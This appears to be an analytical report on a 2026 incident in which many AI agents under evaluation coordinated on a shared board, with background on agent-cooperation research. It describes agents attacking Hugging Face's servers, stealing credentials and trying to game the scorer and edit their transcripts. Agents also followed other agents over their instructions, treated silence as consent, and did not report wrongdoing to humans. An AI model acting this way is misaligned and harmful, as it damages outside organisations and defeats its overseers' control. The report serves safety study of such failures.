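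Agent D had its own copy and used the delay to test it. D hesitated to upload the copy, reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled that another teammate, C, had waited before restoring a file in a similar emergency. D followed that precedent by announcing a countdown, and it uploaded its copy after receiving no veto. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and promised to leave the writing to D while B monitored the target.

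The team got its file back without a quarrel over who was in charge. It was lucky that D had kept a spare copy, and B could have objected to the takeover when it came back. Some agents prepared for this kind of failure. In one of the few explicit trades METR found, two agents agreed to watch over each other's modified targets, apparently so the targets would survive if either agent stopped running.

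The same procedure could also be an empty formality. Another agent proposed something with higher stakes and announced that it would go ahead unless a particular agent vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Agents saw new messages only when they next checked the board, so one busy with something else could easily have missed the whole period. No veto arrived, and the proposing agent treated this as permission to proceed.

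Both D and this agent took silence as consent. D had a better case because the owner had already failed to respond and D was following what its team had done before. Silence within a 40-second limit shows almost nothing about what the other agent would have wanted.

Vetoes could work when agents had time to reply. One agent found it could send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the other agents on the board to approve or veto the idea. One vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The agents were already breaking the rules of the test by using someone else's computer without permission, and the veto did not change that.

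The board had no way to enforce a HOLD. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep observing it. Another found that a different agent had changed its team's shared code despite its HOLD, so a planned job would now run the wrong program. It called the other agent reckless or malign and resolved to change the code back and post a VETO. If the other agent had done the same, they could have kept overwriting each other indefinitely.

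Holds could also encourage agents to take more risks. One agent that had obtained login details for a cloud computing service reasoned that there was no HOLD on them and that nothing posted on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, so it was free to find out what they gave access to. It had come to treat the other agents as the authority on what was allowed, though none of them had the right to give that permission.

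### Signed messages

All these rules depended on knowing who had written a message, but for most of the period any agent could post under any name. Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent worried that somebody might do this deliberately.

CDA23 then announced on the message board that future GO messages would need a signature. It used a standard cryptographic method in which an agent creates two matching keys. The agent signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the other key so that anyone can check the signatures. An impostor who copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

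Message signing spread much faster than mailboxes had. CDA23's key appeared at 07:33, and by 09:51 at least 19 agents had published keys. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. CDA23 sent 90 of these, and the five most active signers together sent about 60 percent. Three agents signed only one message each. Signed messages made up less than 1 percent of the board's traffic for the whole period, partly because the board had been running for more than four days before signing began.

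A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any authority to give orders. It also didn't stop an agent from claiming another's name before the real owner had published a key. Signatures were useful only if readers checked them. Some did, including one that verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones before agreeing to hold off. Another saw a message that seemed to carry FRESHX's signature, wondered whether to verify it, and ran the script without doing so. It then reported on the board that it had acted on signed authorisation.

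## Why agents help one another

The agents on the July board could ignore any assignment, but many did work that helped other agents more than themselves, and some took on experiments that were likely to end their own runs. OpenAI's scorer graded each agent only on its own answer, so they got no credit for this work. Economists study similar choices among people, and a small calculation like theirs shows which of the agents' actions need explaining.

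### The cost and benefit of helping

A public good is something people can use whether or not they helped provide it. On a message board, a method for passing every task would be a public good. Any agent could copy it once another had posted it, but only the agents that developed it would have spent their budgets and risked their runs.

Suppose an experiment would lower an agent's own chance of passing by *d*. The experiment has probability *q* of producing something useful, which would raise the chance of passing for each of *N* other agents by *g*. Together, the other agents gain an average of *qgN* passes, so the group's expected number of passes rises whenever *qgN* is greater than *d*.

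The other agents can gain far more from an experiment than the agent running it loses. In an invented example, running the experiment lowers the agent's own chance of passing by 2 percentage points (*d* = 0.02), and the experiment has a 5 percent chance of working (*q* = 0.05). If it works, each of 300 other agents (*N* = 300) becomes 50 percentage points more likely to pass (*g* = 0.5). On average, the others gain 0.05 × 0.5 × 300 = 7.5 passes in total, while the agent running the experiment loses 0.02 of a pass.

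If the volunteer is still running after the experiment, it can use the result too, and its own expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, slightly more than the 0.02 it loses by running the experiment. If its run ends with the experiment, it loses 0.02 and gains nothing. In both cases it would do better to free-ride, which means contributing nothing and copying the result of another agent's experiment. If all 301 agents try this, nobody runs the experiment and the 7.5 expected passes are lost.

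How much an agent loses by sacrificing its run also depends on how likely it was to pass. If an experiment is certain to end the run, an agent with a 60 percent chance of passing loses 60 percentage points, while an agent with a 1 percent chance loses only one. An agent that believes its task is impossible therefore expects to lose almost nothing by running the experiment.

A sacrifice doesn't always help the group. If the same experiment had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, it would give the other agents an expected 0.15 extra passes in total. An agent that gave up a 60 percent chance of passing to run it would lose 0.6 expected passes, so the group would be worse off. The July agents had little basis for estimating such odds.

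### Little free-riding and little trade

METR noticed no agents free-riding on the July board by working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the research that everyone needed. It also noticed none trying to get agents with different tasks to work on theirs. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction worked only on those tasks, but agents often joined an active project without much thought about what they would get from it. Explicit trades, such as the deal between two agents to watch over each other's modified targets, made up very little of the board's activity.

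METR did not look for free-riding as carefully as it looked for help. Of the twelve searches it ran over its full set of transcripts, one was for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to their own task, and none was specifically for free-riding. An agent that reads the board and uses what it finds without posting also leaves less evidence than one that posts offers of help. There was probably more free-riding than METR noticed, though a group made up mainly of free-riders could not have posted so many answers, files and test results.

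### Self-risking experiments

An agent risked little by ordinary sharing on the board, and it might hope to get something back. Agents also left behind scripts to report on the scorer after their runs had ended. A faulty script could interrupt the scorer and make the agent fail the task, and the agent could not expect anything in return because it would never see the report. One agent reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that setting up such a script would be altruistic because only its peers would see the evidence.

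Other volunteers risked crashing their own runs. On 9 July an agent reported that its container had crashed and restarted, apparently restoring its target. Some of the agents that wanted to swap their targets for easier ones then tried to cause a restart on purpose. Agent 62370 encouraged 53927, which had little budget left, to try a method that might crash it permanently. 53927 said it would run the test and report back, but it never reported back, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. Over the next ten minutes other agents concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

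That evening an agent called for a halt to a different experiment after all the volunteers in it stopped posting. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before this call. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause, but the timing makes it likely.

Agents sometimes needed persuading to help others. KAM1196A promised to sacrifice its run for an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay it for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned run had no score left to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A weighed its reluctance to take an irreversible step and give up its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the group, and decided to keep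 the promise. METR did not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

Other agents wanted EARLY[big], which had much more budget to lose, to end its run early and leave behind a script that would report on the scorer. EARLY[big] questioned whether it should give up its chance of passing for the team, and they told it to go ahead. It then reasoned that its run was poisoned, so its chance of passing might already be near zero and the sacrifice was rational. METR could not determine how the experiment went.

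Both agents thought they would lose almost nothing by sacrificing themselves, because they expected a judge to reject a poisoned run. There was no such judge, so each could probably have passed by submitting the answer it had calculated. The message that METR believes put pressure on KAM1196A even seems to ask it to submit a deliberately wrong answer. If KAM1196A did so, it gave up a likely pass while believing that it was giving up almost nothing, so its decision shows how it weighed that small expected loss rather than the real one.

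Agent 49903, which had first suggested the reporting scripts, withdrew because it believed it had more to lose. It was about to submit its answer with a more ambitious script that might have interfered with the scoring. It estimated the risk to its own task at over 10 percent, perhaps over 20, and the chance that the script would help at less than 5 percent, since it was more than 90 percent confident that its calculated answer was already right. It deleted the script minutes before submitting.

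The reasoning METR quotes from 49903 leaves out what other agents might have gained. With the invented numbers above, a 5 percent chance of helping 300 agents would easily outweigh a 20 percent risk to one. 49903 also thought a strict judge would reject the method, so it may have considered the experiment nearly useless to everyone. Still, it seems to have given its own pass much more weight than a purely group-minded agent would have.

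### Reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face

METR's most systematic evidence about motives comes from its AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
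| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 percent, it was to understand or gain access to the scorer, and for roughly 30 percent, it was to find solutions or records of other runs. Only about 10 percent had any other main motive, including helping.

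These figures fit self-interest better than altruism, but they don't rule out either. Information about the scorer would have helped the agent that found it and every other agent with an impossible task, so an agent could want it for both reasons. At least 18 of the 21 agents with a helping motive must also have wanted this information, because only three of the 100 agents did not. JAN183411, which became a coordinator of the attack, hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its exact task, and also reasoned that it had a large budget and could help the "broader ecosystem".

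METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. Joining was also a much smaller commitment than running an experiment that put the agent itself at risk. An agent with plenty of budget could spend some time on the attack and return to its own task later, so it didn't need much altruism to take part.

### Self-interest and unrewarded favours

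Self-interest explains much of the help that takes little effort. An agent that answers a question today may get an answer tomorrow, and an agent with an impossible task has reason to work on a method that could pass it. Self-interest also explains why 49903 withdrew, and why recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. It doesn't explain why agents left reports that they would never read, or why PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a successor as its budget ran down.

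*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could not expect a favour in return for helping another. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared software project. One agent, the requester, could not finish its tasks unless somebody changed a file that belonged to the other agent, the owner. The rules required such changes to go through a reviewer, which was available for two practice tasks and then unavailable for the next ten. The owner was technically able to make the change itself, but nobody had told it to help, it got points only for its own task, and it never needed anything from the requester.

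With the reviewer unavailable, owners still made the change in 67 to 70 percent of tasks when both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, 42 to 60 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 34 to 43 percent with Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash and about 29 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The ranges come from two versions of the practice tasks. Owners explicitly refused in less than 4 percent of tasks. When they didn't help, they usually did nothing or approved the change without making it. In about half the cases where owners helped, they had only seen a request addressed to the reviewer.

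Owners in this experiment could help others and still pass at least 96 percent of their own tasks. Choudhury and colleagues then made helping harder by cutting the number of turns, or steps, that an owner could take. In these trials, which used only GPT-6-Luna, owners did favours in 86 percent of tasks with 15 turns, 43 percent with eight turns and none with four. With four turns, they still passed 98 percent of their own tasks. When the researchers told owners with four turns to help if they could, they did favours in 87 percent of tasks. Four turns were therefore usually enough to do both jobs, and the owners had put their own work first when nobody told them to help.

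In the July case, the agents with the least budget left were the most likely to join experiments that put themselves at risk. Although this looks like the opposite result, in both cases agents helped more when they believed they had less to lose. An owner with four turns had a task it could pass, and helping might use up the turns it needed. A July agent near the end of its budget with an impossible task expected to fail whatever it did.

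Agents therefore seem willing to help without a reward, but they quickly become unwilling when their own task is at risk. A weak preference for helping and a strong preference for passing would explain most of what METR and Choudhury and colleagues saw. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] are harder to explain this way, since both had doubts and needed pressure from other agents.

### Public-goods and common-resource games

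Games can measure more directly whether agents will give something up to help others, because the experimenter sets what each player gives up and gains. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 language models whose weights anyone can download. In the standard version, two groups of five players played for five rounds, and the researchers ran 50 simulations for each model.

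In their public-goods game, each player has ten tokens. It can keep them, put them in its group's pool or put them in a pool for all ten players. The group pool doubles what it receives and the larger pool multiplies it by 1.5, and each is then shared equally among its members. A player's payoff is

*k* + 2*G*/*m* + 1.5*A*/10,

where *k* is what it kept, *G* is the total in its group's pool, *m* is the number of players in its group and *A* is the total in the larger pool. A token given to the group becomes two tokens, but the giver gets back no more than half of one. A selfish player therefore keeps everything and ends with ten tokens if the others do the same, while players who all give everything to their groups end with 20 each.

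The common-resource game presents the same temptation in reverse. Ten players share a pool of 100 tokens, and each can take up to ten. Whatever remains is tripled and divided equally. A player who takes a token gains one but loses 0.3 from its share of the remainder, and the other nine together lose 2.7. If all ten players take as much as they can, each ends with ten tokens. If nobody takes any, each ends with 30.

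The models rarely came close to the best outcome for the group in the public-goods game (2.4 percent of play) or the common-resource game (0.5 percent). They came close in 64 percent of play in a game where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. A player who expects everyone else to choose 10 does best by choosing 10 too, so it gains nothing by free-riding, and its only risk is that somebody else will choose a low number.

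These models evidently cooperated better when it was also in their own interest. A player that gives away half its tokens is still far from the best group outcome, so the results don't show that nearly all the models were free-riders. Kumar and colleagues note that people usually give 40 to 60 percent in the early rounds of such games and less later on.

Helping others also does much less good in the games, relative to what the helper gives up, than it seemed to on the July board. A player who gives one token to its group creates two, whereas the volunteer in the invented example gives up 0.02 of a pass to create 7.5, which is 375 times what it gave up. Agents that keep their tokens in the games may still be quite willing to make the volunteer's sacrifice. The models in the games were also small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters.

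However, agents sometimes don't help one another even when they would lose little by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) describes a game in which eight language models lost nothing by helping and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. The researchers automated one side of the communication to test whether models had failed because they were unable or unwilling to cooperate. Several capable models withheld information even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. A small reward for sharing improved their cooperation, and clear procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task itself.

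Models that reason at length before acting may cooperate less because they are better at spotting the selfish option. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that such models became free-riders in public-goods games. Kumar and colleagues compared models that write out their reasoning with models that do not and found no such effect on average, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. On a scale from 0 (the best group outcome) to 1 (fully selfish play), it is consistent with reasoning models being anywhere from 0.07 more cooperative to 0.11 less cooperative.

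The July agents reasoned at length and shared freely, so reasoning doesn't have to lead to free-riding. But if o3 withheld information it could have shared at no loss to itself, then the ease of helping on the July board can't fully explain why agents did it, and something must also have inclined them to help.

### Training and similarity between copies

The research model's inclination to help other agents most likely comes from its training in collaboration. Training that rewards a model when its team succeeds will reinforce habits such as answering questions and passing on notes. The model may then keep those habits in a test where it has no official team and gets no reward for helping.

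Other developers also build agents to work together. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" by the July case because agent collaboration is a trend in the industry. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can send their agents to coordinate on a shared message board. xAI has added four agents to its Grok 4.2 model that debate and check one another's facts. Training agents to work together could explain why models from four developers did unrewarded favours in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, but so could the general training that makes language models helpful to users.

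Nobody has tested the training explanation by comparing models that differ only in whether they practised teamwork. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Similarity between copies could have encouraged cooperation in two ways. Helping took less effort because very short messages were enough. Similarity could also have given agents a selfish reason to volunteer, if they believed their copies would make the same choice as they did. If all 301 agents in the earlier example each run a different experiment, at least one experiment will almost certainly work. Each agent then gives up 2 percentage points and gains about 50, whereas they gain nothing if they all free-ride.

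This argument is sound if the agent is right about its copies, but there is little sign that the July agents used it. In the reasoning METR quotes, agents appeal to their peers, fairness and the collective, not to the idea that their own choice would predict what the others did. The cooperation games also count against a simple version of the explanation. The players in each game ran on the same model, yet they seldom reached the best group outcome, although they may not have known that they were copies. Choudhury and colleagues also used the same model for both agents, so we can't tell from their experiment whether an agent would do as many favours for one running on a different model.

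### Deference to the group and imitation of people

KAM1196A's comment about obeying the collective suggests that some agents helped because they felt the board had authority over them. OpenAI's findings also suggest this. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the message board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more likely to take risks such as hacking outside servers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its original task had been an exploit challenge and that it had since diverged into work for the swarm.

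Deference can't be the whole explanation, because agents helped one another before there was a group to defer to. The first agents to answer PHASEONE10841 had no established leader or customs to follow. Most of the agents in METR's analysis joined the Hugging Face attack without citing an assignment, and agents often ignored one another's requests to hold off. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, owners did favours for a single other agent, often without being directly asked.

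Deference probably mattered more when helping required a greater sacrifice. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] both hesitated until other agents pressured them, and both then found arguments for going ahead. We can't tell whether the pressure or the arguments changed their minds, because the messages contained both. Other agents told KAM1196A that its run was poisoned, which made the sacrifice seem smaller, and that it should honour its commitment, which made refusing seem like breaking a promise.

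An agent will also follow instructions not to help others, at least when it loses nothing by doing so. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required, favours stopped completely. When agents were told instead to send requests only to the reviewer, owners still did unasked favours in 61 percent of tasks, because they could see the requests in the shared channel. Without the channel, the rate fell to 20 percent. An agent that has to stay out of other agents' work therefore needs to be told so itself, because telling the others not to ask isn't enough. Many of the July agents disregarded clear instructions to use only the named flaw, but they believed that following those instructions meant certain failure. The owners in the experiment could obey the rule and still pass.

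Imitation of people might explain the form this cooperation took, since the models' training text contains many examples of colleagues sharing credit, keeping promises and making sacrifices for a team. The July agents congratulated and thanked one another, apologised for false alarms, and wrote about altruism and gut feelings. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes their frequent use of capital letters and exclamation marks. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who did not work on the investigation, describing the agents as a "complex mini-society". It also quotes Andrew Hall of Anthropic, who was struck by their focus on collective efforts over individual goals.

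The language alone is weak evidence about motives, because a model trained on human writing would probably explain a selfish choice in human terms too, as 49903 did when it weighed up risks and benefits. Models also don't always cooperate the way people do. In the effort game described above, the average effort in groups of people usually falls towards about 3 or 4 out of 10, while the models in Kumar and colleagues' study mostly stayed close to the best outcome. Human examples may have taught the agents what a team looks like and what to say in one, and later training may have made them more likely to act that way.

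### Ethical hesitation and refusal

A wish to help other agents can conflict with the rules of the test and the interests of outsiders. In one case METR paraphrases, an agent reasoned that keeping a vulnerability to itself might be unfair to other agents, which had their own tasks and deadlines. It also noted that its task did not tell agents to help each other, which made using the board risky. It saw ethical arguments both for and against sharing.

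Agents often recognised that what they were doing was out of bounds, but this seldom led them to stop. METR searched 10 to 30 transcripts for remarks showing this recognition and found many. It found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue out of both self-interest, because its task was impossible, and deference, because its peers were doing it.

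METR describes a single agent that refused to take part in the attack. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and it decided to avoid what it judged to be malicious activity. A different agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept investigating and using stolen login details.

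Agent 38148c made a similar distinction when it vetoed the plan to email a dataset's owner and advised the other agent to get data only through Hugging Face. 38148c also found the stolen Hugging Face logins and a way to read files on the company's servers. It seems to have considered deceiving a person worse than breaking into a computer, so its objection limited the method but did not stop the attack.

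In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six in which an agent considered reporting hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity to a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent that found a private key in some logs called on the other agents for urgent containment, although other agents had probably put the key there.

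Agents might have refused more or less often under other conditions, because OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards and agents that read the board saw hundreds of others already taking part. METR's figures also come from AI agents that tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and so may have missed some wrongdoing or described it too kindly.

Agents can also harm outsiders without realising it. Choudhury and colleagues set some tasks in which the most obvious way for an owner to help would break an absent team's software, though a safe alternative always existed. Across the four models, 44 percent of the favours on these tasks caused such harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, at no more than 1.4 percent. In a further trial with GPT-6-Luna, automatic reports that identified the code that had caused earlier damage cut harmful favours from 44 to 21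 percent, while the share of tasks with a favour rose from 78 to 87 percent. Those owners could help more carefully once they knew about the damage, but the July agents often knew that the attack was wrong and carried on, so information about the harm would probably have done less to restrain them.

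## What the July 2026 group achieved and what it cost

Within hours of the first message, the agents on the July board could calculate the answer to every task. One of them, V8SAME, checked the method against the real answer from its own target. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had calculated. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a judge that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

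### The false belief about the scorer

The agents had good reason to expect a judge. Their instructions said they would fail if they used a flaw other than the one named, and some had found the same requirement in the ExploitGym paper and its public code.

Agents used the board to spread this belief along with the method for calculating answers. One message quoted by OpenAI warned that, according to the paper, capturing the flag was necessary but not sufficient. In its handover notes, PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained its answer. Some agents tried to help newcomers by warning them that seeing the calculated answer to their own task would poison their runs. These warnings steered newcomers away from an answer that would have passed.

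The group of 1,200 did not discover this mistake because a run ends when the agent submits, so no agent found out whether its own answer had passed. PHASEONE[big] saw this problem and hoped that the scripts agents left behind would report the scorer's verdict. As far as is known, the scripts revealed at most the beginning of the command that starts the scorer, and that came from URI23816B's script. If even one agent had reported a pass for a calculated answer, the others would have had strong evidence against a strict judge. Without such a report, the number of agents that believed in the judge was little evidence for it, because they had relied on the same paper or on one another.

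### What happened to the scores

OpenAI concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". It calls their effort a failed attempt at metagaming, which means reasoning about how a test is scored in order to score higher. The conclusion covers agents that already had the right answer, in many cases for days, and kept attacking Hugging Face. Their answers were good enough to pass, so more work could not raise their scores.

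The board itself may still have raised scores. If an agent with an impossible task learned the calculation from the board and submitted the result, it would have passed a task it should have failed. The effect on scores depends on what the agents submitted, which METR did not examine closely. Many of the runs it studied stopped together early on 12 July, probably before the agents could submit anything, and some transcripts were missing their endings. Neither METR nor OpenAI gives a pass rate for the agents on the board.

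Some of them probably did pass this way. Agent 49903, for example, was confident in its calculated answer, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that answer if the agent submitted it. Other poisoned agents may have submitted their calculated answers when their budgets ran out, since they had nothing better. The false belief wasted these agents' effort but did not stop them from passing. It could have made an agent fail if the agent avoided learning the answer, crashed its run in an experiment, or was still looking for a better method when its run was cut short.

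OpenAI's records could show how often this happened. A burst of passes in July on the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved would almost certainly mean that agents had submitted calculated answers. The board might not be responsible for all of them, because OpenAI considers the calculation easy to work out from ExploitGym's public code, and an agent with internet access could have done that alone.

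A simple comparison between agents that used the board and agents that didn't would be misleading. Agents usually turned to the board because they were stuck, so they could have a lower pass rate than the others even if the board helped them.

### Results that needed more than one agent

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Agents built easier versions of many target programs and stored them where the test might load them. They learned a little about how the scorer starts. They shared tools for reaching the internet and tracking crashes, and towards the end they gained administrator access to the package repository. They also worked on interfering with the scorer and altering their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contain small trial alterations.

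None of these efforts succeeded. METR found no general way past the imagined judge by 13 July, and it never saw the test load an easier target. OpenAI found that agents had placed a substitute program in the repository, but no evidence that any test had run it.

The case for needing a group is strongest where an agent can't see the result of its own experiment. An agent that wants to know what happens after it submits, or whether some action will permanently crash its run, needs another agent to observe the result, however large its own budget. METR is less certain that the other milestones required a group, because it did not test how hard they were for an agent working alone. At least one difficult step did not need a team, since OpenAI reports that on 9 July two research-model agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines surrounding their containers.

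A large group also has more chances to get lucky. If each of 500 agents independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a useful flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. Once that agent posts the flaw, the other 499 can use it. The benefit would be smaller in practice because copies of one model tend to try the same things. Still, luck and sharing could explain some of the group's progress without any skilful division of work.

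The board also let projects outlast the agents working on them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that some projects lasted several agent "lifetimes". This helps only if the project is worth continuing, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### How the agents investigated resets

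Containers sometimes crashed and restarted in an earlier state, and the agents' attempt to explain these resets shows how well they could investigate a question together. They wanted an explanation because they hoped a reset would load one of their easier targets or remove the evidence that a run was poisoned.

Early on 9 July, agent 10147 asked whether others had seen such a crash and whether they could cause one. It answered their questions in a series of messages that amounted to a report, and said it didn't know the cause. The loss of 53927 made agents more cautious about forcing resets, but they soon had unexplained resets of their own to study.

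The agents' first theory was that a container reset when it ran out of memory. The theory lost support after more resets, when many agents reported that they had been using very little memory at the time. MIFF46393 introduced the label RESETWATCH for news about resets. Agents also seem to have begun backing up their notes on the board, since a reset erased an agent's recent memory but not its messages. METR found one agent that came across its own messages and did not remember sending them.

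The agents were much worse at forecasting resets. After a larger wave on the evening of 9 July, OUR057A declared that the resets were periodic, estimated when the next would come and told the team working on replacement targets to prepare. The forecast was wrong, and other agents quickly pointed this out. PHASEONE[big] then put US58 in charge of finding either a harmless way to cause a reset or evidence of a schedule. US58 made little progress, and two bigger waves around midnight on the night of 10 July surprised the agents.

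ARC23991NEW measured the time between those two waves and predicted that another would follow after a similar interval. It persuaded other agents to speed up their plans, but no wave came when it expected one. The prediction was a basic mistake, because any two events are separated by some interval and at least a third is needed before there is any evidence of a regular pattern.

Agents also tried to collect better data automatically. C99AD's attempt produced only accidental entries, for which it apologised. NEWSIG then built a working system that posted regular signals to the board, designed so that other agents could tell from a missing signal exactly when a reset had happened and choose between several explanations. The signals stopped early on 12 July. METR's impression, which it did not confirm, is that this revealed a minor detail of how resets worked.

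After about three days, the agents had rejected one theory, made at least two confident forecasts that were wrong, and perhaps learned one minor detail. METR saw no evidence that they triggered a reset on purpose, but it found weak evidence that their experiments had caused some of the resets. If so, the agents were partly studying side effects of their own experiments.

The group was able to drop the memory theory because agents kept seeing new resets and could report the ones that didn't fit it. They had no comparable way to check their belief about the scorer.

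### How the attack on Hugging Face absorbed the group

The agents were spread across several projects until 38148c found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, at about 04:40 on 11 July. Participation then rose from about 20 percent of the 533 active agents to over 90 percent, or from roughly 110 agents to at least 480. METR defines active agents as those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

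Participation rose rapidly from about 06:00, and hundreds of agents changed projects around noon. By 16:00, most of the board's messages were about the attack, including about 90 percent of those that METR's analysis rated as very important. Some agents may have taken part only briefly, so the participation figure may overstate how many dropped all their other work. But in the second half of the day, agents' attempts to break into other systems shifted almost entirely to Hugging Face.

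One confirmed success could draw in so many agents partly because it stood out from the other projects' many partial results and failed tests. Any agent could copy the method with little preparation. Concentrating on a promising discovery can be sensible, and the agents did advance quickly, but this discovery showed only that they could get into Hugging Face's systems. They had little evidence that anything there would help them pass.

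OpenAI's account puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to the tasks, and METR's on their search for information about the scorer. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* records that Cotra had also expected to find agents stealing answer keys, but changed her mind during the investigation. Which account is right makes no difference to the scores, because the agents could already calculate the answers and there was no judge to learn about.

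PHASEONE[big] also assigned agents to check whether Hugging Face's network led to the machines running the targets, but they found no connection. METR attributes the attack's sharp decline on 12 July partly to the lack of results that would help agents fool the scorer and partly to the sudden end of so many runs.

### How goals spread between agents

OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. In one of its examples, an agent considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that its instructions covered only its assigned target and that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the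 board and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI also describes agents that stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and began to collect login details, access and information because these might be useful to the group. This is a bigger change than joining someone else's project, because an agent that gathers login details with no idea how they would help it pass its own task has arguably adopted a new goal. An agent that attacks Hugging Face to learn about the scorer is still trying to pass its task, though by a new method.

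Agents probably adopted new methods more often than new goals, since nearly all the agents in METR's analysis of motives were seeking information about the scorer. OpenAI gives examples of agents adopting goals but does not say how many did. The influence of other agents is also hard to separate from the effect of the situation they shared. Two agents with impossible tasks may arrive at the same plan even if neither persuades the other.

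The way the agents shared information probably made it harder for one agent to use another's discoveries without also adopting that agent's goals. PHASEONE[big] adopted a mistaken belief about the scorer along with PHASEONE10841's useful findings, then directed much larger efforts of the same kind. The search for Hugging Face login details spread in a similar way. PHASEONE10841 began it to see one restricted dataset, but the login details that 38148c posted about a day later gave all the agents something new to exploit.

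### Lost runs, duplicated work and conflicts

Nobody has published a count of the runs that agents lost through coordination. Such a count would include 53927 and probably most of the seven agents that stopped within five minutes of one another on the evening of 9 July. It should exclude the many runs that ended together on 12 July, because METR thinks an outside process stopped them. Any volunteer that crashed after calculating its answer but before submitting it would probably have passed otherwise.

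Agents also repeated a lot of work. The first agents to leave scripts that would report on the scorer often triggered them by accident, and had to explain on the board that these were false alarms. Some of the scripts worked on 9 July, but the agents that PHASEONE[big]'s recruiters found the next day seem to have sent back nothing. METR's search for reports from such scripts found 351 messages, most of which it expects to be false positives.

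Some repetition was useful. The agents trusted the method for calculating answers because V8SAME had checked it against a real answer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew after a second agent reproduced the first result. Repeating a test is wasteful when an agent doesn't know that others have already run it, which could easily happen with tens of thousands of messages on the board. It is also wasteful when the agents all make the same mistake.

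During the attack, agents got in one another's way because they were using the same stolen access. One message quoted by OpenAI was a complaint about an agent called OURC817C, which had many programs running on Hugging Face's servers. According to the message, these programs kept writing to a shared dataset, which blocked another group's work, and OURC817C had ignored requests to pause them.

Another agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the records it wanted, because many other agents using it might prompt someone to patch the service. METR thinks a patch was unlikely to come soon enough to affect that agent. Still, the agent had identified a real limit to sharing. A break-in becomes easier to notice as more agents join, while a method for calculating answers works equally well however many agents use it.

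### Harm to outsiders

The harm to other companies was much more serious than lost runs. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also took login details for several of its systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They modified another private repository and proposed a change to its code, though the change never reached a release. Some private data ended up in public datasets, including evaluation data that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied there.

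Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. At another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, agents used a customer's account to store files and login details. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage there.

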